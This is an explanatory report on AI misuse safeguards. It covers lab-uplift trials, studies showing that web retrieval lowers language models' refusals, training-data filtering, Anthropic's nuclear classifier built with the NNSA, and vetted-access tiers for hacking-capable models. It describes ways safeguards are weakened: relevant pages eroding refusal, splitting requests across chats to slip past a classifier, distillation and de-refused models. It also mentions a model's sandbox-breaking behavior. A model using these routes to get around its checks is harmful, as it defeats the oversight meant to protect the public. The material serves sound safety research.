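Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The upper limit of the 2025 trial's estimate makes an uplift that large unlikely for novices using the models of the time.

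### Why a good plan can fail in the laboratory

Claude Opus 4 was available in both Anthropic's planning trial and the laboratory trial, but only the planning trial found a clear benefit. The results do not strictly contradict each other, because the trials measured different things. A plan can earn marks for its correct steps even if it contains an error that could ruin an experiment.

Some laboratory skills are also hard to learn from text. A beginner has to keep cells free of contamination and judge from their appearance whether they are healthy, and both are easier to learn by watching someone. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. This supports the argument that much of the useful help was already online.

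Novices also struggle to ask good questions and to recognise bad answers. Benchmark questions are precise because experts write them, but a beginner may leave out an important detail. The Hindustan Times describes a study by the research division of Scale AI, an American company, in which novices using language models scored 28% on SecureBio's virology test. That was above the experts' average but only about half of what the latest models scored on their own. The novices may have used older models, which could explain part of the gap. Joe Torres, one of the researchers on the laboratory trial, said models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". People who used the models more did no better on the cell task. By the last week, the model group rated the models as less helpful than it had in the second week, while the internet group had become more convinced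 that a model would have helped.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND that attributes more of the novices' failures to the models. Before assembling DNA, participants had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis credited 56 people in the model group with requesting the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones. Their notebooks showed that only 29 used a workable combination of materials and method in their last attempt. Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29. The lower rate had made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. The higher rate may overstate how well novices in general can do the physical work, since the people who chose correctly may have been more capable to begin with.

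Experts disagree about how much protection inexperience gives. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity specialists risk relying on it too heavily, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The cell task gives their view some support, since more than half of the internet group completed it, although the study's researchers had assumed it would be difficult without a teacher. The DNA and virus tasks are evidence against their view, since most people in both groups failed them even with a laboratory and materials provided.

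### Models newer than those in the trial

The trial's results apply to models from mid-2025. Participants started with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. They gained access to GPT-5 in August and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the trial ended. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes seen in the trial's transcripts and handle poorly worded questions better. They expect that future trials could find more uplift, but they base this prediction on the models' answers rather than on tests with people.

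A search found no laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a trial in which biologists with PhDs scored higher with a model than with the internet alone, but they were experts and their work was on paper. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes biology tests from OpenAI's card, but these don't involve novices either.

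Laboratory trials are slow compared with the pace of new models. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, published an account by a researcher who helped run Active Site's trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out during that time. He also warns that such trials may underestimate how much models can help people outside them, because participants can be slow to learn how to use a model well. He proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether benchmarks, which are quicker to run, still predict how much people benefit. Between trials, companies would release models based on benchmark results, then tighten the safeguards if a later trial raised concerns. Companies could not do this for open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

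## What a search tool does to a model made safe by training

The novices in Active Site's trial used models with their safety classifiers switched off. The public uses models that developers have tried to make safer, partly through refusal training and filtering of the training text. Experiments, most of them on small models, suggest that a search tool weakens both protections by making a model more willing to help with harmful requests and supplying knowledge that filtering removed.

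### Five models with and without search

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested each of five models without retrieval, with Wikipedia and with the open web. Four were small open-weight models of three to seven billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Mistral), and the fifth was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. With retrieval, each model ran as an agent that could decide whether and what to search. Retrieval made the models more useful. For example, Llama's average score on factual questions about Wikipedia content rose from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 5.

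Two of the four safety tests concern bias. BBQ contains questions that invite stereotyped answers, and one part of AIR-Bench 2024 consists of requests for discriminatory content. XSTest has 200 unsafe questions on subjects such as violence and fraud, and SafeArena has 250 harmful tasks for a web agent, such as harassing someone or spreading misinformation. Another language model graded the answers from 1 (biased or harmful) to 5, and its grades agreed well with human grades on small samples. This table averages the published results for the five models, using one of the two web agents in the study. The other agent gave similar averages.

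| Test | Refusals, no retrieval | Refusals, Wikipedia | Refusals, web | Score, no retrieval | Score, Wikipedia | Score, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 90% | 70% | 63% | 4.4 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| AIR-Bench (bias) | 75% | 53% | 52% | 3.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| XSTest | 97% | 80% | 78% | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| SafeArena | 84% | 63% | 61% | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

Most of the drop in safety came with access to Wikipedia, and the web added little, although the paper describes a steady decline as access broadens. A further test on Llama fits this pattern. A single retrieved document lowered the model's refusals and scores, and up to ten documents in each of four rounds of searching lowered them only slightly more. Better search terms tripled the share of relevant documents found but did not make the model less safe.

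Fewer refusals did not always mean more harm. On XSTest, refusals fell by 19 points with web search, but the average safety score fell only from 4.9 to 4.6. The grading rules give a 4 to an answer free of harmful content, so many of the extra answers were presumably harmless. The bias results are harder to interpret. The researchers removed the scenarios around the BBQ questions to make them searchable, which left questions such as whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries. A model that looks up and reports employment statistics may lose marks for stereotyping.

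Yu and colleagues also tested copies of the open-weight models that other people had altered to stop them refusing. Their claim that models with search often behave worse than these altered copies is supported mainly by the bias tests. On BBQ, one of these tests, the altered Llama refused 74% of questions without retrieval, while the ordinary Llama refused 50% with Wikipedia. On the harmful requests, the altered copies were usually worse. The altered Qwen, for example, refused 6% of XSTest questions, compared with 55% for the ordinary Qwen with web access.

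Telling the agent to consider ethics before searching and to check its answer afterwards raised the average refusal rate with web search on SafeArena from 61% to 70%, still well below the 84% without retrieval. The researchers suggest that an instruction to retrieve and answer may compete with refusal training, or that a model given documents may treat its task as summarising them. They could not test either idea properly, because each model chose its own searches and pages, so several things changed at once.

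### Pages that warn against the request

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) removed that difficulty by choosing the page in advance. They paired 320 harmful requests from a public test set with 1,405 real, unaltered web pages. An OpenAI model rated how relevant each page was to the request and whether it opposed or enabled the requested action. Eight open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters then answered the requests with and without a page. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

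The average grade was 1.80 without a page and 2.66 when the model fetched a relevant one while handling the request. The share of answers graded 3 or higher rose from 28.7% to 47.1%. Pages that directly enabled the request raised the average most, to 2.91, but even pages that argued against it, such as safety warnings, raised it to 2.25. The researchers call this the Safe Source Paradox. It appeared in seven of the eight models and was statistically reliable in five.

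When the researchers substituted pages on unrelated subjects, the average fell to 1.72, slightly below the level without a page. The page therefore had to be about the subject of the request to cause the rise. This complicates designing a defence, because search results also need to be relevant to be useful.

The timing of the harmful request also mattered. When the model fetched the page in response to an innocent instruction and received the harmful request only afterwards, the average grade was 2.44, compared with 2.66 when both came together. Nawal and colleagues think a model that has begun to act on a request by fetching a page is less likely to refuse it, which they call commitment bias. Adding a harmless exchange before the combined request achieved only about a third of the reduction, so the longer conversation was not the main reason. Separating the two steps also raised accuracy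 on ordinary trivia questions from 68.5% to 85%. It looks like an easy improvement to an agent's design, though the models' grades remained well above their level without a page.

### Where the harmful details came from

A safety warning should contain little that would help someone do harm. Nawal and colleagues propose that a page on a dangerous subject activates related knowledge in the model's weights, and that the model then uses this knowledge in its answer. In one example, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model refused to write a bomb threat. After fetching a guide for fire wardens on evacuation and reporting, it wrote a detailed threat, although the guide gave no instructions for writing one.

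To separate the page's contribution from the model's, the researchers examined 100 requests for each of two Qwen models, all with opposing pages. They graded the pages as if they were answers. In the cases where the page had made the model's answer more harmful (26 for the smaller model and 28 for the larger), the pages averaged about 2.4 for the smaller model and 1.9 for the larger, while the answers averaged 4.2 and 4.3. Around nine in ten of the three-word sequences in the answers did not appear on the page.

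Rewording alone would produce many new sequences, so the researchers also sampled what each model already knew, using the same model with its refusals removed and no page in the context. The answers shared more vocabulary with this sample than with the page in 11 of 14 cases for the smaller model and 10 of 11 for the larger. These numbers are small, and the comparison included only requests that the unrestricted model could fulfil, which made the model's own knowledge a likelier source from the start.

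In another test, the researchers replaced the dangerous subject's vocabulary on each page with neutral terms and kept the warnings. For the larger model, the estimated probability that an answer would begin like a refusal was 92% without a page, 30% with the original page and 81% with the rewritten one. The subject matter evidently lowered the refusals, since the warnings and the fetching were the same in both versions. This is good evidence about why the model became willing, but it doesn't show where the details came from.

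In the paper's other worked example, a Llama model fetched a fact-check rejecting the claim that Ukraine had committed genocide in the Donbas by cutting off water, and then wrote an encyclopedia passage asserting that claim. The accusation about water was on the page, but the passage's supporting citations were not. An opposing page can therefore supply material as well as prompt the model to use its own. Enabling pages may well supply more, but Nawal and colleagues did not trace the sources of answers based on them.

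### Filtering the training text

If the harmful details come from the weights, a model that never learned them should have less to reveal when its refusals weaken. None of these studies tested that directly. Nawal and colleagues used models with ordinary training, and the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues built for *Deep Ignorance* had not been trained to be chatbots. The filtered models do show how far a developer can keep a subject out of the weights.

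The filter worked in two stages. Another language model had extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology, and a word search flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. A small classifier then read the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. A less strict version used the classifier in the last stage of training, which cut the share of documents removed from that stage's data from 9.36% to 4.96%.

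On the standard multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, a model can score 46% without knowing any biology by always picking the longest of the four options. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version. On multiple choice, they scored somewhat above chance but below the unfiltered model.

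Filtering training data seems to keep facts out of a model but not to prevent harmful behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, whereas a model needs no particular facts to be abusive or comply with a bad request. A filtered model would therefore still need refusal training, which search can weaken.

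### Supplying the missing facts

O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The models answered each question once from memory and once with the abstract in the context, to imitate a search tool. With the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one performed well.

The researchers wanted questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the abstract, so the test shows only that a filtered model can pick out a fact. Planning an experiment from several papers is much harder. The test also gave the model the right abstract, which a model using a search tool would have to find. A model that knows little about a subject may choose poor search terms or fail to recognise the relevant paper, and the test did not measure how much that would slow it down.

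One defence, circuit breaking, did work on supplied text. It is further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous material, and models with it resisted answering the questions even when given the abstract. But it quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the models further on ordinary encyclopedia articles, as a company might when adapting a model to its own documents, whereas filtering still worked after that training. Using both methods therefore gives some protection against either supplied text or retraining, but not against the two together.

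The team also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than missing knowledge. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions.

### A developer's filtering results in 2026

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much larger model whose weights it plans to publish by 4 November. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed hacking-related data from training and kept general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside the company has verified the results.

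This is a much smaller effect than O'Brien and colleagues achieved in biology. The filtering may have come too late. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* describes removals from the middle stage of training and from later practice tasks, but does not mention the main stage. Hacking also uses the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Deep research used published solutions to hacking challenges, which suggests that a search tool might narrow the gap further.

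The filtered model still outperformed its predecessor, Kimi K3. Kimi K3 was well behind the leading US models in tests by British and American government evaluators, published by NIST, the US standards agency. It reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US model. But its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to exploit software flaws. According to ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026), Moonshot accepts that the filtered model can still find security flaws, but says it is less capable of this than other advanced models.

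O'Brien (2026), the lead researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, writes in a series of forum posts that Anthropic's filtering experiments broadly agreed with his team's, but that OpenAI's results were negative.

### What this means for open-weight models

Filtering can't keep an open-weight model away from published science, because whoever downloads the model can connect it to a search engine. But filtering can still make misuse harder, since a search can't return information that nobody has published. Filtering is also one of the few protections that stay with the weights after download, and undoing it takes good training data. The harmless stand-in data and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used had cost over $200,000 to create, and a dangerous collection might need rarer expertise.

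How much this matters depends on uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do. *Deep Ignorance* argued in a footnote that a filtered model with a search tool would probably add little, because an attacker could use the search tool without the model. Stephen Casper, another of the researchers, went further in the University of Oxford's announcement of the study, saying the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after more training.

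O'Brien now thinks the footnote was wrong and the paper made filtering look too good. He writes that he already knows how to code, yet he gets "tremendous uplift" from Claude agents that run his experiments around the clock. Someone who could read the same documentation still benefits from a system that does the work. His example involves an expert using software, so it applies less directly to a novice in a laboratory, where an agent cannot handle the cells. It applies better to hacking, which an agent can carry out from start to finish.

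O'Brien believes that a robust solution would also have to stop a model from reasoning about dangerous material in its context, and that no known method does this reliably. He expects filtering to protect less as models improve. A reader of his posts suggested this could happen because a capable model might work out the missing knowledge from general chemistry and biology. Models with 6.9 billion parameters are too weak to settle whether more capable ones could do this.

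Developers of closed models have more options because they control the search tool as well as the weights. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could filter material out of its model's training data and then let only trusted users connect the model to a database of that material.

### From small models to current products

Larger models lose fewer of their refusals when given a search tool, at least within one family. Yu and colleagues tested four sizes of Gemma on SafeArena. With access to Wikipedia, the refusal rate fell from 82% to 24% for the smallest model (1 billion parameters) and from 91% to 70% for the largest (27 billion). They also tested Operator, OpenAI's web agent of early 2025, which refused 79% of XSTest questions, compared with 97% for a model without tools. Operator could do much more than search, so its other tools and instructions may account for some of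 the gap.

Commercial models varied widely in the tests by Nawal and colleagues. Opposing pages raised the average grade by less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but by 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These averages leave out requests to reproduce copyrighted text, for which an opposing page made four of the six commercial models much less compliant. Some models also rarely retrieved anything. Given a harmful request and an optional browsing tool, o4-mini used the tool 1.4% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 26.7% and the smallest Qwen model 85.1%.

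Most of these experiments tested a model without the classifiers that surround a commercial product. When Nawal and colleagues added a freely available classifier to check the answers, the share of answers graded harmful fell from 46.4% to 5.1% with a fetched page, and from 24.6% to 3.6% without one. The classifier's false-positive rate was 21% to 25% on answers that used a page. A classifier that read only the requests flagged 97% of them, but these requests were openly harmful, and a careful user would be less explicit.

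Neither study included a leading model from 2026. The commercial results suggest that search could have a small effect on the safety of such a model, but they also show that the effect differs between companies. To measure it, a developer would have to run the same safety tests on its own product with search on and off. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent's safeguards with browsing available, which shows how well the whole system held up but not how much browsing weakened it.

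## Nuclear weapons information and the classifier built with the US government

Developers need to know what information is dangerous before they can filter it out of a model or test whether the model will reveal it. In biology, they can hire virologists and read public journals. But much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, so the officials who know which details are secret are not allowed to share them with developers. From 2024, Anthropic worked on this problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear stockpile.

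### Testing without the secrets

OpenAI (2025) tested o3-mini, a model it released in January of that year, by having ten nuclear and radiological experts hold 123 conversations with a helpful-only version. The experts rated how much each conversation could help someone make a weapon. They rated 54 conversations Medium and 61 Low. They first rated the other eight High, but further expert reviews lowered all eight ratings. When OpenAI gave the prompts from those eight conversations to the version with safety training, every answer was rated Low, and most were refusals.

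OpenAI also gave o3-mini two multiple-choice tests written by a nuclear security fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). One had 222 questions on nuclear engineering. The other had 87 harder questions that required calculation, practical know-how or connections between fields. On the harder test, o3-mini did about 10% worse than the earlier o1.

None of this testing used classified information or Restricted Data, the legal category for US nuclear weapons secrets. OpenAI concluded that the released model could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon, but added that its assessment was "limited by what we can test". A tester who didn't know the secret details of a step could not tell a model's correct description from a plausible mistake, so the most worrying answers would be the hardest to assess. OpenAI said a comprehensive evaluation would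 require the Department of Energy.

OpenAI has since given nuclear risk a lower formal status than biological risk. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists nuclear risk as a research category, meaning it could lead to severe harm but does not yet meet the company's criteria for full tracking. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, also from OpenAI, repeats that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Its three risk tiers for weapons mention biological and chemical threats but not nuclear ones.

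### A list that Anthropic was allowed to see

Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a way for a company to use classified knowledge without receiving it. Anthropic's partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began in April 2024, and NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. Unlike OpenAI's experts, they could judge the answers against classified knowledge.

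The government wanted more testing of this kind. In Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Wendin Smith of the NNSA called it a national security imperative to test whether AI could produce outputs that pose nuclear or radiological risks. The month before, President Biden's national security memorandum, *Memorandum on Advancing the United States’ Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, had given the Department of Energy 120 days to seek to develop rapid, systematic tests of AI models for these risks.

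Anthropic could have done little about a model's dangerous answers if the NNSA could not explain what made them dangerous. The agency therefore drew up a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic, whose staff used it to build a classifier.

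Anthropic could not check the classifier by giving its users' conversations to the government, so it took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked that the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

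The indicators describe conversations, and Anthropic still does not have a list of secret facts to compare with Claude's answers. The classifier can detect that someone seems to be working towards a weapon, but it would probably miss a secret that came up in a conversation without the warning signs.

By the time of the announcement in August 2025, Anthropic was already running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. The classifier flagged deliberately worrying test prompts from Anthropic red teamers who did not know about it. It also wrongly flagged conversations about events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news. Anthropic found that these conversations looked harmless in context, once a second system had summarised many flagged conversations together.

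### What zero false alarms can show

In Anthropic's test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. It labelled the other 5.2% as benign, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic put the overall accuracy at 96.2%.

The absence of false alarms is stronger evidence if the test included many harmless prompts. Anthropic's announcement does not give that number, but the published figures allow an estimate. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts. Errors made up 3.8% of all labels, and every error was a missed harmful prompt. Since the classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, about 73% of all prompts must have been harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). If the total was only a little over 300, roughly 80 to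 90 prompts were harmless.

The classifier flagged none of the 85 harmless prompts in the test, which is compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with any false-alarm rate from zero to about 3.5%. If a classifier wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless prompts, the chance that it flags none out of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Anthropic wrote that the result suggested the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions". A test of 85 prompts is too small to establish that, and the Middle East conversations soon showed that the real rate was above zero.

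The estimate of the detection rate is more precise because it is based on a larger number of prompts. With about 220 harmful prompts, the 95% interval is roughly 91% to 97%.

Both calculations assume that real conversations resemble the test prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that the artificial examples were clear-cut and that real traffic was more complex. It does not report whether the final figures came from new prompts. If it reused prompts that had guided its adjustments, the figures would overstate the classifier's accuracy.

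### False alarms when real cases are rare

A low false-alarm rate can still produce far more false alarms than real detections if almost every conversation is harmless. Suppose that ten in every million conversations about nuclear subjects are serious attempts to get help with a weapon. This number is invented for illustration. At the tested detection rate, the classifier would catch nine or ten of them. The number of false alarms depends on the false-alarm rate:

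| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million conversations | False alarms per real case caught |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 35,000 | about 3,700 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 105 |
| 0.01% | 100 | about 11 |
| 0.001% | 10 | about 1 |

The test cannot distinguish any of these rows from the others. Anthropic would have to run about 300,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm to show with the same confidence that the rate was no higher than 0.001%.

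The overall accuracy of 96.2% is even less informative about real use, because it depends on the share of prompts that are harmful, which was nearly three-quarters in the test. In the imagined million conversations, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate while missing every harmful one.

A second review makes these numbers more manageable. If Anthropic's summaries cleared 99 of every 100 false alarms and none of the real cases, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would leave ten false alarms alongside the nine or ten real cases, few enough for people to read. However, a second system can also dismiss a real case by mistake. The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the system responds to a flag. A false alarm takes some reviewing time in a monitoring system, but it could stop a student from finishing nuclear engineering coursework if the system blocks answers.

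Anthropic has not published how many conversations the classifier flagged in real use or what share of those turned out to be harmful, so nobody outside the company can tell which row of the table is closest to reality. Its claim that the classifier performs well on real traffic rests on its own account and a few examples.

### Doubts about the danger

The classifier is less valuable if chatbots add little to the danger, and there are good reasons to think that's the case. According to OpenAI's governance framework, anyone building a nuclear weapon needs fissile material (the uranium or plutonium at its core) and specialised equipment, both of which are hard to obtain. A chatbot cannot supply either, and a government that had both would presumably have its own physicists.

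Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes a broader objection in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She argues that Anthropic has focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on harm from existing technology, such as ordinary chatbot errors. She was discussing the company's safety policy in general, and her argument about priorities does not show that the nuclear risk is negligible.

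Anthropic justifies the classifier by arguing that nuclear conversations are rare but the stakes are high. That is reasonable if the classifier costs little to run and seldom interferes with legitimate use. But it offers limited protection if people can ask another company's model the same questions. Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool. Even if they did, people could still run downloaded open-weight models without the classifier.

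People could also find a lot of nuclear information before chatbots existed. *AI "Born Secret"?*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. This supports the sceptics, because a student could find the information and a paper design is still far from a working bomb. But the US government classified his work despite its public sources, and made it illegal to distribute.

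### Public facts that add up to a secret

The government could do this because US law restricts information about the design, production and use of nuclear weapons from the moment it exists, no matter who produces it or where. Most other information becomes classified when an official decides to classify it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear weapons information in a category called Restricted Data, which lawyers call "born secret". On the government's reading, a person with no clearance who works out a weapon design alone has created Restricted Data.

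The best-known test of this idea is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly magazine, had commissioned the freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about the secrecy surrounding nuclear weapons. Morland had an economics degree, five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, and no security clearance. Over six months, he read public material and, with the Department of Energy's permission, visited weapons facilities and interviewed employees. He put together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. Someone may have leaked classified ideas to him, but he never had access to classified documents.

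The editors sent the department a final draft for comment, and the department asked a federal court to stop publication. The magazine's lawyers argued that the information was already public and submitted a statement from a government laboratory employee that any competent physicist could derive it from an encyclopedia article. The government replied that the article contained sensitive information that was not public, and that it made no difference whether Morland had worked it out himself. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication in March 1979, finding that it could cause grave and irreparable harm.

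The magazine then learned that two detailed government reports on weapon development had been on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, one of the weapons laboratories. The government said it had declassified them by mistake, and Warren ruled that the mistake had not put them in the public domain. The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court had ruled, a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter from Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer, setting out what he had deduced about the hydrogen bomb from public sources. The government dropped its case, and Morland's article appeared in the November issue. The case therefore ended without a higher court deciding whether the government may suppress a secret that someone has assembled from public facts.

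### Compiling sources at speed

A research agent can do in minutes much of what Morland did at his desk. The documents it reads may all be public, in which case access controls would not stop it. A classifier that checked the pages one at a time might flag none of them, because the sensitive information would appear only when the agent combined them. The classifier therefore has to check the finished answer and the conversation that led to it. Even then, it could miss someone who splits the work between separate chats. Anthropic reviews flagged conversations together, but that would help only if the classifier had flagged some of the individual chats.

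The search can also return documents that should not be public. The Los Alamos reports looked like any other reports on the shelf, and a search tool would not distinguish a web page that an official released by mistake from any other page.

It is less clear that a model could repeat Morland's achievement. He relied on interviewing people and visiting sites, which a chatbot cannot do. George Rathjens, an MIT professor, had for years challenged his graduate students to produce a workable hydrogen bomb design from what they could find, and none had succeeded. Morland published a correction a month after his article, based partly on what he had learned during the court case. Combining sources takes judgement about which ones are right, and the experts who tried ChatGPT agent on biology found that it still made serious errors. OpenAI's 87 harder questions tested some of the same ability, but they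 were multiple-choice, so the right answer was always among the options the model was given.

*The Progressive*'s lawyers obtained clearances and attended the closed hearings, but they could not tell their clients what they had heard. The magazine's editors therefore could not learn which parts of their own article the government considered most dangerous. A developer without access to the secrets likewise cannot tell exactly when an assembled answer becomes Restricted Data. To stay within the law, it can only keep its model well away from the subject, which makes the model less useful to students and historians, or rely on indicators from people who know the secrets. Princeton CITP considers it conceivable that AI companies will come into conflict with the Atomic Energy Act, and notes that they regularly discuss their models' weapons risks in public. Those discussions could make it harder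 for a company to claim that it was unaware of the danger.

### How anyone would know that a secret had got out

A claim that a public chatbot had disclosed a nuclear secret would be hard to prove, because the model might have invented the details. Most readers could not tell whether the details were correct, and the people who could tell would generally be forbidden to say so.

An official reaction would also reveal information. During the *Progressive* case, scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained in a letter to a senator that the government's court statements had in effect confirmed Morland's design, which nobody could have confirmed from unclassified sources. The Department of Energy classified the letter. Hansen had already relied on this effect in a competition to design a hydrogen bomb. The first entrant whose design the department classified would win.

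A government that found a real secret in a chatbot's answer would therefore have good reason to say nothing in public and raise it privately with the developer. It would also have reason not to deny wrong answers, since denying some claims and not others would show which ones were true. A lack of confirmed cases would be only weak evidence that chatbots have not revealed such secrets.

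## Giving vetted users answers that others are refused

Few people outside government need detailed answers about building nuclear weapons, so a developer loses little by refusing everyone. But in cybersecurity and biology, many people do legitimate work with the same information an attacker would want. For example, to show that a flaw in a bank's software is serious, a security tester may need code that takes advantage of it (an exploit), and a criminal planning to rob the bank would want the same code.

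A model can't tell these two people apart by their requests alone. Either could claim to work for the bank, and the model has no way to check. Trusted access therefore relies on evidence from outside the conversation. The developer checks who users are and what work they do, then relaxes some of the safeguards on their accounts.

### One model in two versions

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Glasswing began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic announced about 150 more in early June. On 9 June, Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5, to the public. It also released the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards,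 called Claude Mythos 5, at first only to Glasswing partners.

Classifiers check requests to Fable. If they flag one, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The classifiers also look for distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a competing model, because that person could release the new model without safeguards.

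Anthropic set broad limits on Fable. The cybersecurity classifiers covered most steps of an attack as well as exploit writing. With them on, Fable made no progress on Anthropic's hacking tests, though nobody in those tests tried to evade the classifiers. Most biology and chemistry questions went to Opus instead of Fable. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It widened the block because it worried about well-resourced attackers and because the new model could do research tasks useful for both gene therapy and designing dangerous viruses. To release Fable sooner, Anthropic accepted that the wider block would turn away legitimate researchers.

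Later versions block fewer requests. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September version could look for flaws in software but not write exploits for them. Requests for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and for finding flaws in compiled programs still went to the Opus models. The restriction on compiled programs presumably hinders attackers more than defenders, since defenders usually have a program's source code and attackers often don't. The biology safeguards flagged harmless medical and elementary biology questions 85% less often than at Fable 5's launch, but research questions still went to Opus. Anthropic released the current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less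 sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

For most work, the two versions perform almost equally well. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2 on a test of scientific research tasks. Penetration testers and research biologists lose much more to the safeguards, because the safeguards cover their main work.

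### How Anthropic vets users

In October 2026, Anthropic added Mythos to its existing scheme for security professionals and divided the scheme into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the conditions.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
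| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and business registration number. All applicants describe their security work. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs evidence that Anthropic can check independently, such as a professional accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. A company's in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over each system approves the test in advance. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. All three tiers prohibit extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that overload a system.

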